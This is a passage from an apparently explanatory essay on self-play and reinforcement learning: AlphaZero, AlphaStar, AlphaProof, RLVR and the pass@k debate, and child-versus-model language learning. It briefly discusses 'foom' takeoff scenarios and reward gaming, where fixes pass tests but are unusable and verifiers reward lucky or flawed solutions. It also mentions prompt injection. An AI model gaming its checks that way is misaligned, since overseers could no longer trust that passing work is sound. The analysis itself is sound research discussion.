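When the game ends, the rules determine the result $z$, which is 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Each position in the game becomes a training example, together with the search's move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the result. Training then adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to reduce the loss

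$$\ell = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in predicting who wins. The second is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't memorise its games. The updated network guides the next round of searches, and the loop repeats.

### Why it climbs

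In the experiments on model collapse, each model learned to imitate the output of the previous one. AlphaGo Zero's network, by contrast, learns to imitate the output of a search, which plays far better than the network alone. After 40 days of training, the network without search had an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program, with search, had 5,185. A player rated 200 points higher wins about 75 percent of games. If the formula holds for such a large gap, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games. The network therefore has a much stronger player to imitate, and the search improves as the network does.

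A search that relied only on the network's estimates would repeat any mistake the network made consistently. The rules of the game correct such mistakes, because they determine the score of any simulation that reaches the end of a game, and every finished game gives the network an actual result to learn to predict. Accurate estimates should appear first for positions near the end of a game, then spread back towards the opening over many rounds of training.

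The program also keeps its play varied by making random noise a quarter of the move probabilities at the start of each search, so the search may try even moves that the network rates poorly. In AlphaGo Zero, a new network could generate training games only after winning more than 55 percent of 400 games against the best earlier one. AlphaZero dropped this test and still improved, which suggests that the search and the rules were enough without it.

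Self-play, like mathematical proof, requires no outside information, because it only uses computing power to work out part of what the rules imply.

### What the programs achieved

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, *Science*, December 2018) gives the longest account of AlphaZero's results. The table combines those results with AlphaGo Zero's. Stockfish was a champion chess program, Elmo was a champion shogi program, and AlphaGo Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

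| Program and game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, Go | 4.9 million | 3 days | AlphaGo Lee | Won 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, Go (larger network) | 29 million | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | Won 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155, drew 839, lost 6 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2 percent |
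| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | Won 61 percent |

Accounts of AlphaZero sometimes give much lower figures for Go because the first version of the paper reported 21 million games in 34 hours (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). In *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018*, Yamashita (2019) pointed out the change and asked whether it was a typing error.

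To find out how much human games would have helped, the AlphaGo Zero team trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It played better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught network was playing better within 24 hours. The match against AlphaGo Master is a less clean comparison because Master started with human games but also used hand-designed features, and either could have held it back.

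AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later abandoned some of them for variations that were new to professionals. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up almost immediately, so it evidently didn't learn the game in the same order people do.

The short training times required a lot of hardware. AlphaZero generated its games on 5,000 specialised chips, so its nine hours of chess training would have taken one chip about five years. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), which describes an open reimplementation, calls the computational expense significant. McAllester (2020), in *AlphaZero Results*, estimates that AlphaGo Zero's first three days of training included about eight years of thinking time, because it played roughly a thousand games at once.

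The programs also needed far more practice than a person does. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 20 years would play 73,000 games, or 1.5 percent of the 4.9 million that AlphaGo Zero played. Self-play removed the need for human data by making practice games very easy to generate, but it did little to show that AI can learn from a small amount of experience.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson

AlphaGo Zero revived an old argument about "foom", an extremely rapid takeoff in which one AI system outgrows the rest of the world. The economist Robin Hanson had argued that foom was unlikely because ability depends mainly on accumulated knowledge and many specialised components, which no single laboratory could build quickly. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, replied that the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better without it. In the original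 debate he had said, "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought the result supported this.

Yudkowsky also stressed how quickly Go programs improved. In about two years, they went from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any of them. People achieved this by simplifying and improving the design, without any AI system redesigning itself. He argued that if ordinary research could produce such a jump, a rapid takeoff might not even need self-improvement.

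He accepted that Go is a closed system, but pointed out that people had still taken centuries to learn it well. He suggested that sceptics might now fall back on a new assumption, that the real world contains facts even a very fast mind can't learn quickly. Reed's argument about customers, elections and wars is close to this assumption.

Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was another in a long list of simple, general tools. Computers had long been superhuman at sorting lists and fitting straight lines to data, yet most useful software still combined many tools in complicated ways. He expected a system as broad as the economy to be complicated too, so he thought one more tool was weak evidence about whether a small team could overtake everyone else. He said the complexity of existing broad systems, such as the human brain, would be better evidence.

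Language models have since partly supported both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One fairly simple network design now handles an enormous range of tasks, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. But these models got their breadth from the writing of millions of people, which fits Hanson's claim that accumulated knowledge was what mattered. AlphaGo Zero did without such knowledge only in Go, where self-play could replace it.

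### What self-play needs

The AlphaGo Zero paper lists everything the program was given before training: the rules (including how to score a finished game), the shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position makes no difference. AlphaZero did without the last of these and still won most of its games against AlphaGo Zero, so the rules matter most.

When the rules of a game are known, a computer can quickly work out exactly what each move leads to. AlphaZero could examine about 60,000 chess positions a second. A manager deciding whom to hire can't calculate the result of each choice this way. *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model* (2020) describes a later DeepMind program that relied less on being given the rules, because its search used a model of the game that it had learned for itself. But it still practised on games that a computer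 could run quickly.

The method also requires a clear result. The rules of Go determine who won, so the program can score its own games. No comparable rule determines whether a legal contract was well written or a marriage counsellor gave good advice. A person or another model could act as judge, but training would then reward whatever the judge approves of, whether or not it is good.

Finally, the learner needs practice at the right difficulty. A beginner who plays only against a champion loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad. When a program plays itself, its opponent is always exactly as strong, so the result is as uncertain as possible and provides about 1 bit of information. An attempt at a problem that a model solves once in 100 tries provides only 0.08 bits. Most jobs have no opponent that improves along with the learner. Cybersecurity is an exception, because attackers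 and defenders can improve together on a simulated network.

Silver and Sutton's plan to train AI on experience in general would require substitutes wherever these conditions fail. Three cases show how hard it has been to find them.

### StarCraft and the need for human games

In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map. The game has fixed rules and a clear winner, and it takes little compute to run, but self-play starting from random moves didn't work. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues estimate in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that a player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with at most 362 in Go, and a game involves thousands of actions.

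This makes new strategies hard to find by chance. Suppose an agent has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries aircraft instead, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training will push it back towards ground units. It would have to happen to carry out a long and precise series of actions to discover that aircraft are useful.

DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, therefore began by imitating recorded human games, which alone made it better than 84 percent of ranked players. DeepMind (2019) announced that RL then raised it above 99.8 percent. The researchers also measured how much each use of human data contributed, in a smaller experiment with one map and one type of match.

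| Use of human games | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then RL | 1,020 |
| As above, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| As above, with rewards for following strategies from human games | 1,540 |

The agent without human data was much worse than the game's own "Very Easy" opponent, which was rated 418. Starting from human play wasn't enough either, since RL added only 84 points until the researchers also used human play to guide it during training. An agent with far more computing power or a better way to explore might have managed without human games, but this experiment provides no evidence of that.

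Playing an equally strong opponent also caused problems in StarCraft, where strategy A may beat B and B may beat C, while C beats A. An agent that plays only its current self can cycle through such strategies forever, always beating its latest version without getting better overall. In the smaller experiment, an agent trained by simple self-play won, on average over training, only 46 percent of its games against the earlier version of itself that it did worst against. Mixing in older opponents raised this to 71 percent.

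To train the full version of AlphaStar, DeepMind ran a league of agents for 44 days. Some agents trained to beat every opponent, while others trained only to find weaknesses in those agents. By the end, the league had produced almost 900 players. The resulting agents played as well as excellent human players, but their advantage over humans was much smaller than AlphaZero's in chess. The online matches also didn't test whether people could learn to exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

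### AlphaProof and the supply of problems

Mathematics meets more of the conditions. AlphaProof, the DeepMind theorem prover that Silver and Sutton use as their example, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them. Lean takes the place of the rules of Go by determining which steps are legal and when a proof is complete.

Unlike an opponent in self-play, a theorem doesn't get harder as the prover improves, so AlphaProof needed a large collection of problems. These came from human mathematics, but people didn't have to supply most of the proofs. According to Nature Asia (2025), a summary of the paper in *Nature*, the system automatically translated mathematical statements into 80 million formal ones, then learned to prove them through RL.

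Translation mistakes do less damage here than mistakes usually do in synthetic data. If a mistranslated statement is still true, the prover practises on a slightly different problem, and any proof that Lean accepts is correct for the statement as written. If the statement is false, the search for a proof wastes computing power, but no false proof enters the training data.

At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems, the equivalent of a silver medal. The researchers reported limits on other kinds of difficult problems. Olympiad questions are also unusual because someone has already checked that they are interesting and have a solution of reasonable length.

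### Why cars learn slowly

In the self-driving case study that Transformer cites, Narayanan and Kapoor found that safety limited how quickly each version of a car could learn. Go programs don't face this limit, because losing a game hurts nobody. In its first run, AlphaGo Zero produced a new version of its network about every six minutes, some 700 in three days, and each was tested in 400 games. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a carmaker would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident that a new version is at least as safe. A thousand cars each driving 100,000 miles a year would take three years to cover that distance, so testing 700 versions one after another would take 2,100 years.

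In practice, self-driving car developers learn from near misses and minor faults, which are much more common than fatal crashes, and they test extensively in simulators. But a simulator can contain only the behaviour that somebody recorded or thought of. If its pedestrians always stop at the kerb, a car trained there will learn that it needn't slow down for them. Go doesn't have this problem, because the practice games follow exactly the same rules as real ones.

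The case is strong evidence about work where mistakes are dangerous and rare events matter, such as surgery or running a power station. It is weaker evidence about tasks that a system can practise in a closed-off area or whose results it can undo.

AI research is somewhere between Go and driving. Companies can test methods safely on their own chips and compare each new method with the best so far, a standard that rises as methods improve. But the computing time needed depends on the size of the experiment. A company with 100,000 chips could run 4.9 million one-hour, single-chip tests in about two days. If each test took 1,000 chip-hours, all of them would take more than five years. Automated researchers could therefore practise on small experiments almost as freely as AlphaGo Zero practised Go, but they would get far fewer attempts at ideas that work only at large scale.

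## Whether reinforcement learning takes language models beyond their human data

AI companies now train language models in a loop much like AlphaGo Zero's, with a verifier in place of the rules of the game. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), has made models far better at mathematics and programming without showing them how people solve the problems. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives a model new abilities or mostly makes it better at using what it learned from human text.

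### One problem, eight attempts

Suppose the model has to find how many positive whole numbers divide 360 exactly, and the verifier has the reference answer, 24. The model writes eight solutions. Two of them factorise 360 as $2^3 \times 3^2 \times 5$, add one to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$. The other six either multiply the exponents without adding one, or list the divisors one by one and miss a few. The verifier gives the two correct solutions a reward of 1 and the others 0.

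A common training method called GRPO then compares each reward with the rest of the group. In the notation of Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, attempt $i$ gets the score

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. In the example, each correct solution scores about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the correct solutions and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. Because the verifier checks only the final number, a solution that reached 24 through two cancelling mistakes would earn the same reward as a sound one.

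If all eight attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all eight 99.2 percent of the time. Cai and colleagues point out that the problems just beyond a model's reach, from which it would learn the most, are the most likely to be wasted in this way.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave the first detailed public demonstration in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It applied RL directly to a base model with 671 billion parameters, without first training the model to imitate worked solutions. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated, the reward depended only on fixed rules that checked the answer and the format.

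The resulting model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6 to 71.0 percent on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for high-school students, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). It scored 86.7 percent when the researchers had it answer each question 64 times and took the most common answer. Guo, Yang and colleagues later published the work in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

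R1-Zero still depended on human writing, which was used to train its base model. Its reasoning was also hard to read and switched between languages. To make the finished model, R1, DeepSeek alternated RL with supervised fine-tuning, including one round on about 800,000 examples, many of which were the model's own best answers. R1 scored 79.8 percent on the AIME. Rewarding the model for sticking to one language slightly lowered its test scores, which gives a little support to Silver and Sutton's view that human language isn't the most efficient medium for reasoning.

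### Whether the base model could already do it

A large jump in accuracy doesn't show that a model has learned something new. It might have been able to solve the problems all along, but only occasionally. To find out, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

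$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Accuracy can rise while pass@k falls. For example, on a test with two problems, a base model might solve one in 10 percent of attempts and the other in 2 percent. If RL raises the first rate to 90 percent and lowers the second to zero, average accuracy rises from 6 to 45 percent. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model could solve only the first.

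In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL-trained models did better with one or a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its RL-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) kept falling.

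With so many attempts, a model could reach some correct answers by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest school-level problems it had solved, and found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25. Programming problems, where a wrong solution rarely passes every test, showed the same pattern. The researchers concluded that RL draws out reasoning the base model already has, whereas distillation from a stronger model can add new reasoning.

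They also compared six RL algorithms. With each one, the trained model's accuracy in one attempt was still more than 40 percentage points below the base model's accuracy in 256 attempts. RL could therefore improve these models much more without teaching them anything new.

### The dispute over ProRL

Other researchers suspected that such training runs had been too short and too narrow. In a 2025 project called ProRL, Nvidia researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer and on a wider range of puzzles. They reported that the trained model solved some problems that the original model never solved, however many attempts it had.

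In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), several of whom had worked on ProRL, tested the ProRL models with up to 16,384 attempts per question. They confirmed that RL had enabled the model to solve new problems in a few kinds of puzzle. But across roughly 3,400 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that the original model missed and failed 175 that the original had solved.

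Some of these changes must be due to luck. A model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 1,000 about 37 percent of the time, so even two identical models would appear to differ on such questions. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

The 2026 studies extend the comparison to other models and tasks. *What Broke & Why* reports a test of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through RL on school arithmetic. The table compares their results with two from Wu and colleagues.

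| Model and task | Solved in one attempt, earlier → later (%) | Solved in many attempts, earlier → later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ProRL, colouring graphs | 12 → 96 | 100 → 100 (2,048 attempts) |
| ProRL, counting animals' legs | 4 → 28 | 40 → 30 (1,024 attempts) |
| Qwen3-14B | up 2.1 points | 66.7 → 63.3 (64 attempts) |
| OLMo-2-1B, school arithmetic | 58.0 → 61.3 | 94.5 → 96.9 (256 attempts) |

The last two results are too small to be strong evidence. On a test of 30 questions, the fall for Qwen3-14B would be a single question. Bangera and Gupta used 128 problems for their 256-attempt test, so the increase they found was from 121 solved problems to 124. They take this as proof that the model already had the knowledge, but one would expect pass@k to rise if the model had learned something. Their earliest measurement also came 200 steps into RL, so they can't say what the model could do before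 RL.

Their stronger evidence comes from the model's internal activity. They planted mistakes in its arithmetic and trained simple detectors to find traces of them inside the network. The detectors worked about equally well at every stage of RL, so training didn't seem to change how the network represented these mistakes.

In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared base and post-trained models on tasks that require using tools over several steps. They expected post-training to matter more here, because the web contains few records of such work. Yet on a simulated shopping website, the largest base model in Google's Gemma 4 family completed over 85 percent of tasks at least once in 128 attempts, while its post-trained version completed only 56 percent. Post-training did raise the share of tasks the model completed every time, from 0 to 26 percent.

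Across 14 pairs of models and three sets of tasks, the base model gained more from extra attempts than its post-trained counterpart in 36 of 42 comparisons. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RL, because the companies behind the models haven't fully disclosed their training methods, which often include imitation as well. The researchers also gave the base models a helpful prompt and a more forgiving way to call tools, and they turned off the post-trained models' extended reasoning, which is much of what RL is supposed to improve. The largest models had about 35 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show what happens in the much larger systems at the leading companies.

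### When training adds an ability

Making a model more reliable at small steps can let it complete long solutions that it almost never could before. If a solution has $m$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $q$, it completes the solution with probability $q^m$. With 200 steps and 90 percent reliability, that is about one chance in 1.4 billion, so the model would practically never succeed. If practice on shorter problems raised reliability to 99 percent, it would succeed 13 percent of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL creates complex abilities in roughly this way, by perfecting simple skills until the model can chain them together. The calculation assumes that the model never notices and corrects a mistake, and that it knows which step comes next.

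In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) tested when reinforcement learning (RL) takes models beyond their earlier training data by controlling all the data the models were trained on. They trained small models, with 100 million parameters, on artificial word problems requiring 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with RL on problems of different lengths, and counted a solution as correct only if every step was right.

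For problems of the original lengths, RL increased the share that the models solved in one attempt but not the share they solved within 128 attempts (pass@128), as Yue and colleagues had found. But when the researchers trained the models on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve only occasionally, pass@128 rose by as much as 42 percent, and the models also improved on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were much too hard. Zhang and colleagues think this reconciles the two sides, because the studies that found no new ability mostly tested ordinary mathematics and programming, which pre-training had already covered well.

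Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, reached a similar conclusion with three small models, but found that having all the component skills isn't always enough. Some models could reliably carry out every step of a task but learned nothing from RL, because they never happened to combine the steps in a successful attempt. A modest number of examples showing how to combine the steps led to successful attempts that RL could reward, and the models then improved substantially.

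Cai and colleagues did something similar for contest mathematics. In each of three rounds, they picked 10 problems that took a model more than 32 attempts to solve and 10 that it just failed to solve in 256. A teacher model wrote careful solutions to all 20, and they trained the original model on these before resuming RL. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. About 60 worked solutions were apparently enough to produce this gain, but they came from another model, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to solve harder problems without such help.

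Imitation had a similar advantage in one of Wu and colleagues' experiments, which trained the same model on the same problems by either supervised fine-tuning or RL. On one test, RL scored higher with a single attempt (41 percent to 36), but fine-tuning scored higher with 256 attempts (67 percent to 55).

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the dispute unresolved but describes an emerging consensus that the effect of RL depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. The experiments mostly fit that view. They also suggest that a leading company, with no stronger model to learn from, would have to find the first successes through search.

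A company may have enough compute for such a search. Suppose it has 1,000 problems that its model solves once in 100,000 attempts. If the model makes 100,000 attempts at each, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, it will solve about 63 percent of them at least once. It would generate a trillion tokens, which takes about 1 percent as much arithmetic as pre-training a model of the same size on the 33 trillion tokens used for DeepSeek-V4. If the model solved a problem only once in a billion attempts, the same search would almost certainly fail.

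The dispute also matters less for the human-data objection than it may seem, because it is about what a base model could already do, and a base model's limits aren't the same as people's. If a base model attempted an open mathematical problem 100,000 times, one attempt might contain a proof that nobody has written before. If a verifier identified that proof and training made the model more likely to produce others like it, the model would have gone beyond its human data, even if RL had only made an existing ability more reliable. RL could also teach a model something it couldn't do before, such as counting animals' legs, without adding to what people know.

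### Models that write their own problems

RL also needs a continuing supply of problems at the right difficulty, because an improving model will outgrow any fixed collection. Zhang and colleagues suggest repeatedly testing the model and choosing problems that it fails on the first attempt but solves when given many, though people or machines still have to write those problems.

Absolute Zero, a 2025 system, has a language model write its own training problems. The model writes short computer programs and turns them into puzzles, such as predicting what a program will print or finding an input that produces a given result. The system checks the answers by running the programs. It rewards the model for solving puzzles, and also for inventing ones that it solves sometimes but not always. People don't supply any problems or answers, but they choose the programming language and the kinds of puzzle,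 and the model has already learned to program from human code.

R-Zero, from the same year, uses two copies of a model to practise mathematics. One writes questions and gets the highest reward when the other's answers are about evenly divided. The most common answer becomes the reference answer, with no outside check. If 35 percent of the attempts are correct and 45 percent make the same mistake, training will reward the mistake. R-Zero reports that these reference answers became less accurate as the questions got harder, as the work on model collapse would predict for a loop without an independent verifier. The main results cover only three rounds, too few to show whether improvement could continue for long.

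Running programs on a computer avoids this problem but, like using a proof checker, doesn't show whether a task is worth doing. A model trained this way could therefore become very good at following programs that are hard only because they are long and tangled.

### Tasks without a reliable verifier

All these methods work best where a program can check whether an answer is right. *SARL* (2026) calls this dependence a "bottleneck of verifiability" and proposes rewarding the structure of a model's reasoning instead of its answer. That could teach models good reasoning habits in fields without clear answers, but a well-organised argument can still be wrong.

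Developers might not need a verifier for every field if training models in checkable fields also improved them in others. Reed doubts that this happens to any great extent, and notes that when Patel pressed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on the point in an interview, Amodei kept comparing RL to the early days of pre-training. Amodei presumably meant that models began to generalise once their training text was broad enough, and will do so again once RL covers enough tasks. This is possible, but an analogy is weak evidence for it.

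Zhang and colleagues tested this more directly, in small-scale experiments. They wrote problems with the same underlying arithmetic about different subjects, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school, and made one subject rare in pre-training. When that subject made up 0.1 percent or less of the pre-training data, the models failed to carry their skills over to it, even though half of the RL problems were about it. When it made up 1 percent, with only very easy problems, RL produced models that could handle even the hardest ones.

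This result partly answers the data objection. A company may need only simple examples from a new field, and RL can build the harder skills on top of them. But if the 1 percent share refers to tokens, it comes to 100 million tokens in a 10-billion-token training set, and for many jobs companies don't have that much data.

Even in programming, tests verify some tasks only in part. Reed gives the example of software fixes that pass automatic checks but that maintainers would reject. Suppose 30 percent of a model's attempts pass the tests, and half of those are good enough to use. RL gives every passing fix the same reward, whether or not it is usable. Training might therefore double the number of passing fixes while the share of them that are usable stays at half, or even falls if bad fixes are easier to learn.

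Checking the intermediate steps as well as the result can help. Zhang and colleagues found that rewarding correct steps made their models less likely to reach right answers by invalid reasoning. They could check the steps automatically because they had generated the problems and knew how every quantity depended on the others. A software project has no such answer key, and its maintainers may object to a fix because it is hard to read or will cause problems later.

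### How little each attempt teaches

Even with a perfect verifier, the model gets at most one bit of information from whether an attempt succeeded or failed, and an attempt can be very long. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that this makes reinforcement learning extremely inefficient compared with pre-training, where the model gets feedback on every token.

The earlier scaling formula gives a rough idea of the difference. Yue and colleagues let their models write up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. For a model like Chinchilla, human text of that length contains about 47,000 bits of information that the model didn't predict. Most of this is detail that no model could learn to predict, but roughly 3,700 bits are avoidable error, compared with at most one bit from an RL attempt of the same length.

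Some bits are more useful than others. Much of what a model learns from an ordinary web page concerns style or minor facts, whereas the result of an RL attempt concerns exactly the skill the developer wants to teach. RL also needs no new human text, so a company with little data but plenty of computing power might accept the inefficiency. The inefficiency becomes a more serious obstacle as tasks get longer. If an attempt takes an AI agent a full day, 100 attempts give the developer at most 100 bits for 100 days of computing. Scoring ten stages of the task separately could provide up to ten times as many bits, but someone has to decide what counts as progress at each stage.

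### Who builds the practice environments

People currently do most of that work. Reed quotes the AI researcher Zhengdong Wang, who says that each increase in scale used to bring a bundle of new abilities, "but now we put in the work to unlock each one."

AI companies could afford to build environments on a large scale. At Mechanize's rate of one engineer-week per environment, 1,000 engineers could build about 50,000 in a year. If each engineer cost $300,000 a year, that would come to $300 million, or about $6,000 per environment. Transformer reports that AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside suppliers, and cites guesses that they use around 20 percent of their computing power to generate data themselves.

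Scarce expertise is harder to buy. Peter McIntyre's company, for example, needs people skilled at attacking AI systems. Its environments teach models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a model reads, and an environment with a weak attack would be too easy to be useful. Higher pay might draw these experts away from other companies but wouldn't quickly produce more of them.

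Models can already do some of this work. Transformer describes how AI can generate large numbers of mathematical problems and keep those with verified answers. A model can also remove part of a working program and use the program's own tests to check another model's attempt to rebuild it, and there is plenty of existing software to use. Forethought expects AI systems to eventually write sophisticated tests and scoring guides, and to design environments around the weaknesses they find in themselves. They would then have to set tasks that go beyond any existing software, with no finished human version for comparison.

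Sceptics told Transformer that outside such fields, models don't understand messy real work well enough to simulate it, and can't learn to understand it without data from that work. This problem is probably easiest to overcome in AI research, because a company can check its simulated research tasks against real experiments on its own chips.

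## Why children need far less language than models, and whether the gap can close

Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the language in a model's training set. If AI could learn as efficiently, the size of the web would hardly matter, and practice environments and work recordings would be much cheaper to provide because models would need fewer examples.

### How large the gap is

Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimated that children in talkative homes hear up to about a million words a month. At that rate, a child has heard 100 million words by about age eight and nearly 160 million by 13. Some children hear only a tenth as much. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is 120,000 times what the eight-year-old has heard. Even counting reading, Frank's rough upper estimate for a well-read 20-year-old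 is 400 million words, still 30,000 times less than Llama 3's total.

The comparison leaves out what each learner ends up knowing. A leading model can explain tax law in Portuguese and write programs in a dozen languages, which no eight-year-old can do, and much of its training text goes towards such knowledge. Frank adds that researchers usually test models on hard reasoning problems and children on simple tasks with plenty of help. He still expects a gap under fairer tests, because adults pass most of the tests designed for models after hearing far less language than models are trained on.

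### Training models on a child's budget

A more direct comparison gives a model only as many words as a child hears. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, has one track limited to 100 million words and another to 10 million. Since 2025 the rules have also limited total exposure, which includes repeated readings, to ten times those amounts. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a thousand-word article read ten times, which counts as a thousand words of data but ten thousand words of exposure.

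The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compared the best models from the first three rounds of the BabyLM challenge. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent, and their combined judgement scores 96 percent. A model can learn most of the grammar in this test from 10 million words, about as many as a child in a talkative home hears in ten months.

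GPT-BERT is trained both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden words using the text on either side. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a larger language model. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so GPT-BERT's scores may overstate how much a model can learn from the amount of language a child gets.

For the 2025 round, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues retrained GPT-BERT on the competition's own text (*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, 2025). The table gives average scores on a wider set of language tasks.

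| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, an older design | 49.1 | 55.4 |
| GPT-BERT, best version | 57.3 | 63.0 |
| 2025 winner | 58.3 | 58.4 |

GPT-BERT trained on 10 million words beat GPT-2 trained on 100 million, so the better method helped more than a tenfold increase in text did. But GPT-2 was a deliberately simple baseline, and progress since GPT-BERT has been uneven. In 2025, the winner of the smaller track, a model whose training focuses on the words it predicts worst, scored only slightly higher than GPT-BERT. The winner of the larger track, a diffusion model, scored well below GPT-BERT.

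Some of the 100-million-word models match a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but they fall short of both Llama and people on tests of language understanding. They also know very little about the world. On EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge that also uses pairs of sentences, the 2025 models did only slightly better than guessing. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes a 2026 entry that had the highest EWoK score in the larger track when the paper was written, at 59.5 percent. The model ranked among the top seven of 55 overall.

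Models evidently need much less text to learn the form of a language than to learn how the world works. A five-year-old knows that a dropped cup falls, but she probably didn't learn this from language.

### Sight, touch and conversation

Children hear words while they see, hold and taste the things the words refer to, which gives them much more data than the words alone. At Villalobos and colleagues' rate of 30 tokens per picture, and one picture per second, everything a child sees during 12 waking hours a day until age 13 comes to about 6 billion tokens. Llama 3's training set is about 2,400 times as large. Sight can explain the rest of the gap only if it is far more informative than this conversion implies.

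Experiments with visual data have had mixed results. Scientific American reported on researchers at New York University who trained a model on video from a camera that one child wore, and suggested that the right kind of data could narrow the gap dramatically. But *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) reports that no model trained on both pictures and text has beaten the BabyLM organisers' baselines. The organisers dropped the separate image track for the 2026 round. Captioned photographs are a poor substitute for handling objects, and the image data the organisers provided may have limited the entrants. Blind children learn to speak fluently, so sight can't be essential, although they still have touch and conversation.

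According to Technology Networks, Caroline Rowland of the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics has proposed that children learn quickly because they take part in the world, combining information from several senses with social cues. A parent can answer the question a child has just asked, or point at the dog while saying "dog".

BabyLM tried a simple version of this. In the best 2025 entry, the model finished a story, a larger model graded the result for coherence, readability and creativity, and the grades served as rewards for RL. The model scored 54.4 on the language tasks, and no entry in that track beat the best models trained on text alone. A grade for a finished story contains much less information than a parent's reply, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

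Parents also simplify their speech, but that seems to matter little for models. Bazin and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-2 learned grammar as well from 4.3 million words of conversations with children as from the same amount of Wikipedia. The evidence from children is mixed. Tsimane children in Bolivia learn to talk despite hearing very little speech addressed to them, but some studies found that children learning English benefit much more from such speech than from what they overhear. Children may be using gestures and shared attention, which a transcript leaves out.

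### Choosing what to learn

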